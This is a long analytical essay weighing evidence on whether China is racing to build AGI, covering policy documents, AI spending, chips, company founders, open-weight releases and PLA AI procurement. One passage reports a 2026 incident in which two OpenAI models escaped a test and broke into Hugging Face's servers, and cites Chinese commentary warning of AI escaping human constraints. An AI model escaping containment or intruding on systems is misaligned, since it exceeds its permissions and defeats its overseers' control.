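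The Skeptic uses an opinion article in People's Daily to explain what China's leaders meant in 2023. In February 2025 the same newspaper carried an article by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Believer cites this article, and the Skeptic responds by talking about the ministry's funding round instead. If the earlier article is evidence of what the leaders meant in 2023, Gao's should be some evidence of their thinking in 2025. Neither article is an order, though, and the ministry's small data centres are better evidence than both.

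### Three documents from 2025

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势), as the Jamestown article translates it. Elsewhere the article translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which sounds much less like a race with a finish line.

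Xi plainly wanted China to get ahead in AI, though not necessarily to build AGI. He asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China could control itself. Both would help an AGI project, but they would also help a country that feared losing access to foreign chips. None of the remarks that the Jamestown article quotes from the session mentions AGI. The article infers a "tacit endorsement" of AGI partly because Xi spoke soon after DeepSeek's success, and partly because the official term "new generation AI" has supposedly included AGI since 2017. The second reason depends on a disputed reading of the 2017 plan.

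In June the industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general large models" (通用大模型) and large models for particular industries. From this, the Jamestown article concludes that AGI had become part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy", which is its weakest inference. A general large model, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, can answer questions on almost anything, while an industry model is built for a field such as steelmaking. The ministry was drawing much the same contrast that People's Daily had drawn in 2023.

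The State Council's AI+ plan followed in August. Its numerical targets are all for adoption. AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and be in use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads these figures as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, because the targets are unenforceable as they stand. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that the State Council gave no guidance on measuring penetration and let regions adapt the plan to their own conditions.

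The Jamestown article calls these "AGI-linked targets". The label is partly justified, because the plan also calls for large models for scientific research and gives AI agents a central place, and many American researchers expect better agents and scientific models to lead to AGI. But a country could reach 90% penetration with the models of 2025. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and expected it to decide the contest with the United States, would be unlikely to make the use of smart devices in 2030 its most prominent goal.

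### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

In the second week of March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. In a passage on new technologies such as AI agents and robots, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum post, notes that this phrase is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

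In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer says the plan is the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI. That is true only if the phrase in the 2017 plan doesn't count. She thinks the plan uses the cautious word "explore" either because Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to general AI, or because it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out its priorities for the year, did not mention AGI. In her view, AGI was important enough for the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the work report.

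The rest of the document gives more support to the hawkish reading. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The government writes of "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors such as storming fortified positions. Chorzempa finds this strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The comparison gives doves only limited support, since the US openly seeks dominance in its plan, but it shows that governments can write this way about AI without having an AGI project.

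The plan's provisions on compute may matter more than its half-sentence on AGI. Triolo reports that the government will explore building "ultra-large intelligent computing clusters". A race to AGI would need such clusters, but so would companies serving a billion users. The government also wants a national network to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Schaefer reads this as an attempt to get more out of scarce chips. The network would also spread compute among many users, though a hawk could fairly answer that if the state can direct computing work across the country, it can also concentrate it.

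The government uses its strongest language about dependence on other countries. It promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields where China relies on foreign suppliers, but it promises only to explore AGI. The same officials approved both phrases in the same document, so comparing them is better evidence of those officials' priorities than either phrase alone. Still, China would first need an advanced chip industry if it planned to race to AGI later.

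### Where the two analyses go wrong

The Jamestown article and ChinaTalk's Skeptic discuss much of the same evidence.

| Evidence | Jamestown Foundation, October 2025 | ChinaTalk's Skeptic, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 plan | It made AGI a research target | Beijing's priorities were narrow uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars |
| City and provincial programmes | They turned AGI into an explicit goal | The fine print is about health care, government services and urban management |
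| The AI+ campaign | Adoption and AGI research support each other | It covers "literally anything but AGI" |
| Company founders who want AGI | They show that the state now thinks AGI is attainable | They are ambitious, but the government has other priorities |

The Jamestown article is right that adoption and advanced research can go together. American companies also sell their current models to pay for the next ones. But the article treats nearly every sign of adoption as a sign that China is pursuing AGI. If a factory chatbot and an AGI laboratory both count as evidence, no Chinese document could count against the theory. The article says that Xi's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions", although he did not use the term. Some of its local examples are similarly weak. The "general AI" competitions that Inner Mongolia and Anhui held in 2023 were contests for applications.

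It also leaves out the Politburo's April 2023 sentence, the clearest reference to general AI by China's top leaders. Its best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. The institute's task is to build agents with humans' core cognitive abilities, which is AGI by almost any definition. In April 2025 Shanghai also published a programme for general AI that covered robots, science and brain-inspired systems. So parts of the Chinese state have funded work on AGI for years.

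In a footnote, ChinaTalk sets a demanding test for belief in AGI. A believer must think that AI is likely to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive areas within years rather than decades. A government could fail that test and still be running a slower race. The Skeptic also dismisses the AI+ campaign with jokes about AI rice cookers and karaoke machines, but the State Council had not yet published the detailed plan. ChinaTalk warned that its arguments were a snapshot of early 2025 and said it would look again if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their tone in public.

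Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved back and forth since 2017 between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how strong the leaders thought China's technology and economy were. It is therefore risky to treat current policy as a direct continuation of the 2017 plan, as the Jamestown article does. It is also risky for doves to assume that the cautious wording of March 2026 will last.

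### What Chinese scientists published

CSET tested China's interest in AGI by studying scientific papers rather than government statements. Its researchers searched papers by Chinese authors, in Chinese and English, from 2018 to 2022 for work on technologies that could lead to AGI. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a "significant body of research" concerned these technologies. The researchers found that this work involved a broad range of people and was most concentrated around Beijing, and that foreign contributions helped but were not its main driver. They concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

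This is a good reason to reject the idea that the Chinese term is always an empty label, but it doesn't show a race. American and European scientists were also working on possible routes to AGI in those years, so we would expect such papers from China with or without a race. A race would be more likely if Chinese scientists had moved into the field much faster than scientists elsewhere after an official instruction. The researchers are also spread more broadly than they would be in a concentrated national project. The study period ends in the year ChatGPT came out, so the study can't show how Chinese science responded to it.

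### Which texts are diagnostic?

Most of these documents would probably exist whether or not China was racing to AGI. Large countries publish plans to lead in new technologies, and Chinese leaders often speak of seizing opportunities and winning advantages. The 2017 plan, Xi's April 2025 remarks and the 2026 military metaphors are therefore very weak evidence of a race.

The ministry's 2023 response to the Politburo is stronger evidence against a race, because small data centres and a heading shared with the metaverse are hard to explain if the leaders had ordered one. But it is old and doesn't show what they have wanted since. The adoption targets are good evidence that spreading AI is a priority, but only moderate evidence against a race, since a government can do both. The best recent evidence for the doves is that the five-year plan uses the word "explore" and the accompanying work report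 doesn't mention AGI. The work report was an excellent opportunity to tell officials about any coming mobilisation for AGI, but it covered chips and AI+ instead.

The Beijing institute and the city's measures show hawks are right that the Chinese state has some interest in human-level AI. They don't show a race to build it, because a state exploring AGI as one of many research fields would fund them too.

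A national document that gave an AGI project first claim on chips would be much stronger evidence than any of these, as would a ban on releasing the best models openly. The one hint of such a ban is a Reuters report from July 2026, cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. They were only considering these limits, and they might have wanted either to protect a lead or to keep dangerous tools from hackers.

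### Does fear of superintelligence suggest restraint?

In 2026, Chinese officials and state media began to say more about losing control of AI. In February, China Daily's English-language article *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was "better to slow down a bit" for safety than to seek quick success, and that countries with advanced AI bear the greater responsibility. In July, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

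A week later the website of the party journal *Qiushi* carried a commentary on an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) reported growing agreement that loss of control was a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer and blamed America's market-led policy for giving too little attention to safety.

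In September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI's dangers that ranked threats to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberthreats second. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that the essay did not mention human extinction. The column also reports that China rejected Silicon Valley's warnings that month as "fearmongering".

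Two months later, *Qiushi* also published a warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

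Some Chinese readers take the term to mean a looser "intelligence burst", but the stronger meaning fits better in a sentence about AI with its own goals and a threat to human survival. A more serious doubt is about the warning's authority. Xi backs the demand that people keep control of AI, and Qing Yuan repeats it almost word for word, but the sentence about survival may be only the journal's view. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026) repeated that sentence on Qiushi's website on 27 November. This suggests that nobody senior had objected, but a journal repeating itself is weak evidence of wider backing.

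The essay does not propose slowing down either. The warning is one sentence in a passage that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also criticises countries that impose export controls. The essay suggests that governments start by cooperating on easy subjects such as disaster relief.

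ChinaTalk's Believer argued in 2025 that people who don't expect AI to be transformative have no reason to fear that it will destroy humanity. That is right, so the *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that some people close to the party's leadership now take superintelligence seriously.

The essay shows belief in AI's power, but it is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do about superintelligence, including whether it would show restraint. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both fear losing control of AI, and both want the United States to stay ahead partly for that reason. Chinese leaders could reason the same way, or they could decide to hold back or seek an agreement. A government with any of these plans might publish a warning, because doing so has almost no downside for Chinese leaders, especially while the most alarming incidents involve American companies.

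Rules that burden Chinese companies would be better evidence of restraint. China already requires companies to get permission before they release chatbots. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for a licence. But a company can keep training better models while it waits, so these rules slow public release more than they slow research.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could cover training as well as finished products, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The promise is hard to evaluate until there is a text, partly because the Chinese word for "safety", 安全, also means "security". China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, doubts that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging as much as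 some Western researchers believe. The law might deal only with harmful content and leaked data, which would mostly serve the party's long-standing concern with stability. But if it let regulators halt a training run because the model might escape control, it would hold back China's leading laboratories, and a government racing to AGI would be reluctant to pass it.

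## What do China's spending, chips and companies reveal about its aims?

Official plans are easy to write, so spending and chips are a useful check on them. But most of the money in Chinese AI belongs to companies, whose aims may differ from Beijing's.

### Spending per year

Two Chinese pledges that looked like the start of a race in early 2025 were smaller per year than comparable American spending and plans, as ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out. Alibaba said it would put 380 billion yuan into cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its capital spending over the previous decade. That came to about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon had spent in 2024. The Bank of China offered AI and related industries 1 trillion yuan over five years, or $28 billion a year, against the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, a planned network of American data centres.

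Chinese spending has risen fast since then. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported that the research firm Rhodium Group expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The Chinese total is about 19% of that. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each planned to spend more than the 13 Chinese companies combined, and Meta planned to spend about as much.

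| Chinese spending | Total | Per year | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's promise, February 2025 | 380 billion yuan over three years | $17.5 billion | In 2024: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
| Bank of China's promise, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion | Stargate's plan: $100 billion |
| Alibaba's actual spending, April to September 2026 | 118 billion yuan in six months | About $35 billion | Amazon in 2026: $220 billion |
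| 13 listed companies, 2026 | 932 billion yuan in one year | $139 billion | Four companies in 2026: $720–740 billion |

Alibaba is spending well ahead of its own schedule. Its three-year promise implied about 127 billion yuan a year. It invested 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Quarterly figures in 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Cloud profit doubles as Alibaba spends 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter"), add up to another 118 billion over the next six months. If the three years began in April 2025, Alibaba had used about 64% of the money by the halfway point, though some of this spending was unrelated to AI.

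China's spending is growing relative to America's, at least for now. BOFIT cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese ones in data centres in 2025, and the 2026 ratio is nearer five to one. The rating agency Moody's doesn't expect the ratio to keep falling. It forecasts that China will spend $165 billion in 2027 and the US nearly $1 trillion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

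### What the totals leave out

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is unlisted, so it should fall outside Rhodium's 13 companies. Crowdfund Insider reports that it was planning capital spending of up to $70 billion. If it spent all of that in 2026, the Chinese total would rise to about 29% of the American one. The American total overstates spending on AI because Amazon's figure includes warehouses as well as data centres.

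Prices also distort the comparison. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to more expensive chip components, and ByteDance raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% as memory costs rose, according to Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. Some of the extra money therefore bought the same compute at a higher price. Cheap electricity and construction help Chinese companies, but many of them have to use weaker chips.

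State money is harder to count. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists government budgets, loans from state-controlled banks and state-backed venture funds alongside company investment. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan for a national network of data centres, costing 2 trillion yuan over five years (about $60 billion a year) and running on at least 80% domestic chips. Trivium China (2026) noted that officials had announced the same figure in January 2025, as the total investment they expected the network to attract. Some of that investment is probably company money, so adding the figure to Rhodium's total would count that money twice.

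These totals also don't measure how much anyone is spending on AGI. The Bank of China's trillion yuan also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. Alibaba says carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies are using more of its cloud services. American companies also rent out their data centres to ordinary customers, although more of their spending is motivated by hopes for AGI.

### Too little interest or too few chips?

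Low spending on the most advanced models could mean that China's leaders have little interest in AGI. It could also mean that Chinese companies want AGI badly but can't get the chips.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave investors the second explanation in May 2026, according to a transcript that leaked in July. "What stops us scaling is compute," he said, not a lack of desire to scale. He estimated that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while China's largest use tens of billions. DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to train an 800-billion-parameter model of this kind, not counting the chips needed for other research. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

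The transcript is probably genuine. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in a closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?") that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. But neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it when Zhang wrote about the meeting in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang was also speaking to investors, who are more likely to fund a founder who says he lacks only resources.

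Alibaba's behaviour supports him. In November 2026, as Washington tightened its rules on chips, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He also cut his forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to 30–45%, according to 王 (2026), *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* ("With food delivery behind it, Alibaba pours money into AI"). A company that shrinks its plans when the rules tighten must have wanted more compute than it could get. But Alibaba would want that compute for its cloud customers even if it had no interest in AGI.

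Chinese AI companies are short of money as well as chips. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train the largest models even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan it was raising. Investors put $12.4 billion into private Chinese AI companies in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stan. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, thinks financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. A July commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argued that companies invest too little because most of the benefit of AI goes to the rest of the economy.

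The shortage of money is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the shortage of chips, because Beijing can't quickly produce more advanced chips but could fund a few laboratories whenever it chose. In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, the national AI investment fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total, while its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion of his own, according to Sinocism (2026). A government that expected AGI to settle its contest with the United States would probably have offered its most famous laboratory much more. A hawk can answer that more money would have bought few extra chips. Liang said that Huawei's newest AI systems were good enough and that the main limit was how many Huawei could make.

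Beijing also helped cause the shortage. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how financial rules from 2018 and a crackdown on technology companies in 2021 cut off much of the industry's private funding. Those decisions predate ChatGPT, so they reveal little about what China's leaders want now.

#### Are the chips in one place?

A government racing to AGI with too few chips would probably pool them for one large training effort, while one that put adoption first would spread them among many companies and cities. In early 2025 the evidence pointed to adoption. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in principle enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across many small clusters and a lot of them were underused.

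Liang made a similar complaint in May 2026. He said that too many Chinese companies were building their own large models, which scattered resources and wasted some of them. He expected three or four companies to survive and the others to give up when profits fell. He did not mention a government plan to merge the companies.

At the end of 2026, companies still seemed to be buying chips for their own purposes. On 2 December, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. According to 王, Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design unit. Until recently, Chinese developers usually trained models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run them.

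None of this rules out a secret cluster. Beijing might also think that several competing companies will reach AGI sooner than one state project would, which is roughly the approach that got the United States this far. So the scattered chips are good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence that Beijing doesn't care about AGI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China's narrower investments as a deliberate attempt to spread productivity gains and avoid a bubble. That description fits the government better than it fits DeepSeek, whose founder says he would build much larger models if he could.

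Better evidence may come in 2027. Early that year, Alibaba plans to start mass-producing a chip with three times the computing performance of its current one. As Chinese chips improve and become more plentiful, a chip shortage will explain less of what China does. If the government then directs most of the best chips to one or two laboratories, the hawkish reading will become much more plausible.

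### What the founders want

Several leaders of China's top AI companies say openly that they want AGI. Liang told investors that DeepSeek works only on "the main line of AGI" and treats its products as by-products. He said that reasoning models came first and agents second, and that the next step is a model that can keep learning. After that he expects a "singularity", when a model can do everything people can and develop its own successor. He puts robots last, whereas some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) had reported Liang's commitment to AGI in June, before the transcript leaked.

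The other well-known statements are older. ChinaTalk collected them in early 2025:

- **Eddie Wu, Alibaba:** AGI is the company's "ultimate goal". Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.
- **Yang Zhilin, Moonshot:** AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".
- **Tang Jie, Zhipu:** The company was doing research on superintelligence and how to align it, with the "aim to lead the world".

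Wu's reason is commercial, and any ambitious engineer could have given Yang's. Only Tang spoke of leading the world, a common promise from companies everywhere. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, disagreed, saying at the time that the best AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to get there.

These statements are good evidence about the companies but much weaker evidence about the state, which did not found DeepSeek and owns little of it. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic noted that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. The premier's meeting led to support for using large models widely, for example in phones and computers.

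Hawks are right that private ambition still matters. The Chinese Communist Party can stop a company from doing almost anything, so it has at least allowed these laboratories to pursue AGI. If the leadership later wanted AGI quickly, it could take over their existing work. Washington has some of the same options with American companies, but Chinese companies have far fewer ways to refuse.

DeepSeek's decision to take outside money is also evidence about whether American pressure drives Chinese racing. The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. If so, DeepSeek sped up because a rival's technology had improved, regardless of US government policy. This is closer to ordinary business competition than to two governments misreading each other, but it could still speed up companies in both countries.

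### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

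The choice of test matters because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Results on public tests may therefore somewhat overstate Chinese models' abilities.

All these studies compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. A Chinese company could keep a stronger model closed, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Liang himself estimated that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months, far more than any of these tests suggest.

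He also told investors that he hoped to reduce the gap to between three and six months, using about a twentieth of the Americans' compute. That is an odd target in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, where finishing three months behind might mean losing everything. It makes much more sense for a company that expects several firms to share a large market, and Liang said he expected DeepSeek to be one of many very large AI companies. The target may also reflect what he thinks he can achieve with the chips he has.

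### Why give the models away?

People give three explanations for China's open-weight models: generosity, business strategy, and a bid to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Liang gives the first two. He says that DeepSeek intended open release from the start and that a company trying to keep all of AI's benefits for itself would be "abandoned by history". He also explains why DeepSeek loses very little by releasing its models.

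DeepSeek sells access to its models at a price that pays back the cost of the hardware in ten months, which Liang describes as roughly a sixfold profit. Anyone can download the same model and sell access to it, but an outside company's costs may be twenty times as high as DeepSeek's. Such a company could undercut DeepSeek if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its own costs, but would lose money matching a price of six times those costs. DeepSeek can therefore give the model away and keep most of the customers. Liang admits that he could double the price without losing much business, so he is showing some restraint, but he won't cut it further because few new customers would come.

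The bid for dependence is harder to reconcile with how open weights work. A user who has downloaded a model can run it indefinitely, change it, and host it on American machines. Dependence would come from needing the next version, or from the cloud services that Brookings describes Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent selling in emerging markets. If dependence were the aim, we would expect Chinese companies to close their best models once enough foreigners had built products on them, or to make new versions run well only on Chinese chips. DeepSeek is adapting its models to Huawei's chips, but it needs those chips itself, so this isn't clear evidence of that aim.

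China's open model releases are better evidence that it isn't racing, since a racing government should want to stop them. Liang has promised that even DeepSeek's strongest future models will be open, according to the fuller transcript on the news site Huxiu (2026). Such a promise is easy to make before the models exist. Beijing has so far let open releases continue, which is stronger evidence of the government's aims than a founder's promise.

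### Theft or catching up?

The most bitter dispute between the two countries' AI companies is over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale "distillation attacks" on its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported similar attacks. American companies call this theft because they generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor. A defender can reply that followers in every industry study the leader's products, and that American companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking the owners.

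Neither side can easily prove how much distillation helped. An American company can see which accounts sent it suspicious questions, but not what anyone did with the answers. The finished model's weights also contain no list of the texts used to train it. Chan notes in his Brookings article that distillation has technical limits, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, because the case for keeping chips and models away from China is stronger if Chinese models are mostly copies.

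The dispute over the ethics of distillation is of little help in judging China's aims, because a laboratory would have reason to distil American models whether it wanted dominance or just customers. Distillation matters more for judging China's capability. If much of Chinese models' performance comes from training on American models' answers, then China's ability to keep up depends partly on continued access to those models, and the gap would probably widen if American companies found a way to block the copying.

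## What does China's military use of AI reveal about its aims?

Hawks treat AI purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as a clue to how Beijing intends to use the technology, because an army buys AI to win or deter wars, while companies may want it only to make money. The purchases are good evidence that China is preparing for a possible war with the United States over Taiwan. They reveal much less about whether its leaders want dominance beyond Asia, and almost nothing about a race to AGI.

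### Intelligentised warfare

Bresnick (2024) explains in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation means modern vehicles and weapons, informatisation means connecting them through networks, and intelligentisation (智能化) means adding AI and related technologies. In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up the last stage. The goal for 2027 is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", as translated in the US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). So the PLA is adding AI to forces it has not finished equipping or connecting.

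The PLA calls its main idea for using all this "multi-domain precision warfare". It would work roughly as follows:

1. Satellites, ships, drones and other sensors collect data on the enemy.
2. AI combines the data and looks for weak points, such as a communications hub that many units depend on.
3. Software helps a commander to choose among them quickly.
4. Missiles, aircraft and cyberattacks hit those points together, to paralyse the enemy's forces without having to destroy them all.

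The Pentagon is certain that the enemy in these plans is the United States. But the PLA has published no official account of how to fight an intelligentised war, and Bresnick thinks the vagueness is deliberate. Military theorists have speculated instead, and one quoted in CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* expects Star Wars to "become a reality".

Hawks can cite Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Doves can cite Stokes's (2024) testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, that Beijing sees the stages as necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare. A military that thinks it is behind would want both to catch up and to get ahead, so neither remark shows which reading is right.

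### How military-civil fusion is meant to work

China's large state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA wants help from private companies and universities. The policy of drawing them in is called military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. Under this policy, officials try to lower the barriers that keep newcomers out of military contracts. They also bring soldiers and civilian researchers together through conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks.

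The drone maker Sichuan Tengden shows what Beijing hopes for. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. The company then sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

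Officials now use the term less often in public, but the effort seems to have grown. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, describes a broader "national strategic integration" that joins the most important parts of China's economy, science and armed forces. Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that China is probably getting better at mobilising civilian resources for military purposes.

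The evidence suggests that military-civil fusion is less complete than some hawks imply when they talk as though every Chinese company were already part of the military. Private companies still face high barriers to military work, and state-owned companies remain protected from competition for major weapons. The PLA also advertises for suppliers, which it would have less need to do if it could simply order any laboratory to do its work.

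### What the PLA bought

CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning*, the first large study of Chinese military AI contracts, covered 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The PLA appeared to be spending about as much on AI as the US military, according to The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat*. That finding predates ChatGPT and can't show how the two militaries compare now.

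McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to sort the documents and checked a sample by hand. Of the 1,560 organisations that won contracts, they looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Known value of their contracts | Average contract |
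|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies won the biggest contracts. The electronics group CETC won the most, with 90. The most successful company with no declared state ownership was iFlytek Digital, which won 20, including one for a speech-translation system and one for decision-support software. Its owners have close ties to iFlytek, which helped build China's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

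Universities did applied military work too. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones could reorganise itself during a mission. Tsinghua University, which has many foreign partners, won a contract for software that generates false targets for drones, possibly to test their aim.

The sums were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year. Alibaba's recent capital spending, at about $35 billion a year, is roughly 130 times as much. The number of notices grew by about 20% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, from 1,039 to 1,249. (McFaul and colleagues put the increase at 16%, but their own counts give 20%.)

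### What it asked for

Contract notices often give little detail about what a product does. The PLA's requests to suppliers give more, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. Many were for tools to help officers make decisions. The PLA has a particular reason to want these, because its leaders don't fully trust their officers' judgement. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

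In many other requests, the PLA asked for ways to find ships and submarines, an area in which the United States has an advantage. It also wanted to track satellites and to build a library of material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Much of the rest was mundane, including sea-fog forecasts, gates that read number plates, and software to detect whether people had been gambling on their phones.

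Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer from this that the PLA is trying out many ideas quickly and expects some to fail. This is the military equivalent of an adoption-first strategy. None of the requests they describe is for building AGI, and the PLA seems to want existing models, including DeepSeek's, for particular jobs.

### What published tenders cannot show

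A public procurement request shows what someone in the PLA wanted, but not whether the product worked or whether any unit uses it. The public requests also omit classified purchases and major weapons. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. The public requests could have revealed little about those aircraft, and they would not reveal a secret military AGI project either.

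The public records probably also exaggerate the role of private companies. The PLA seems to publish requests partly to reach suppliers it has never worked with, whereas it can approach CETC directly.

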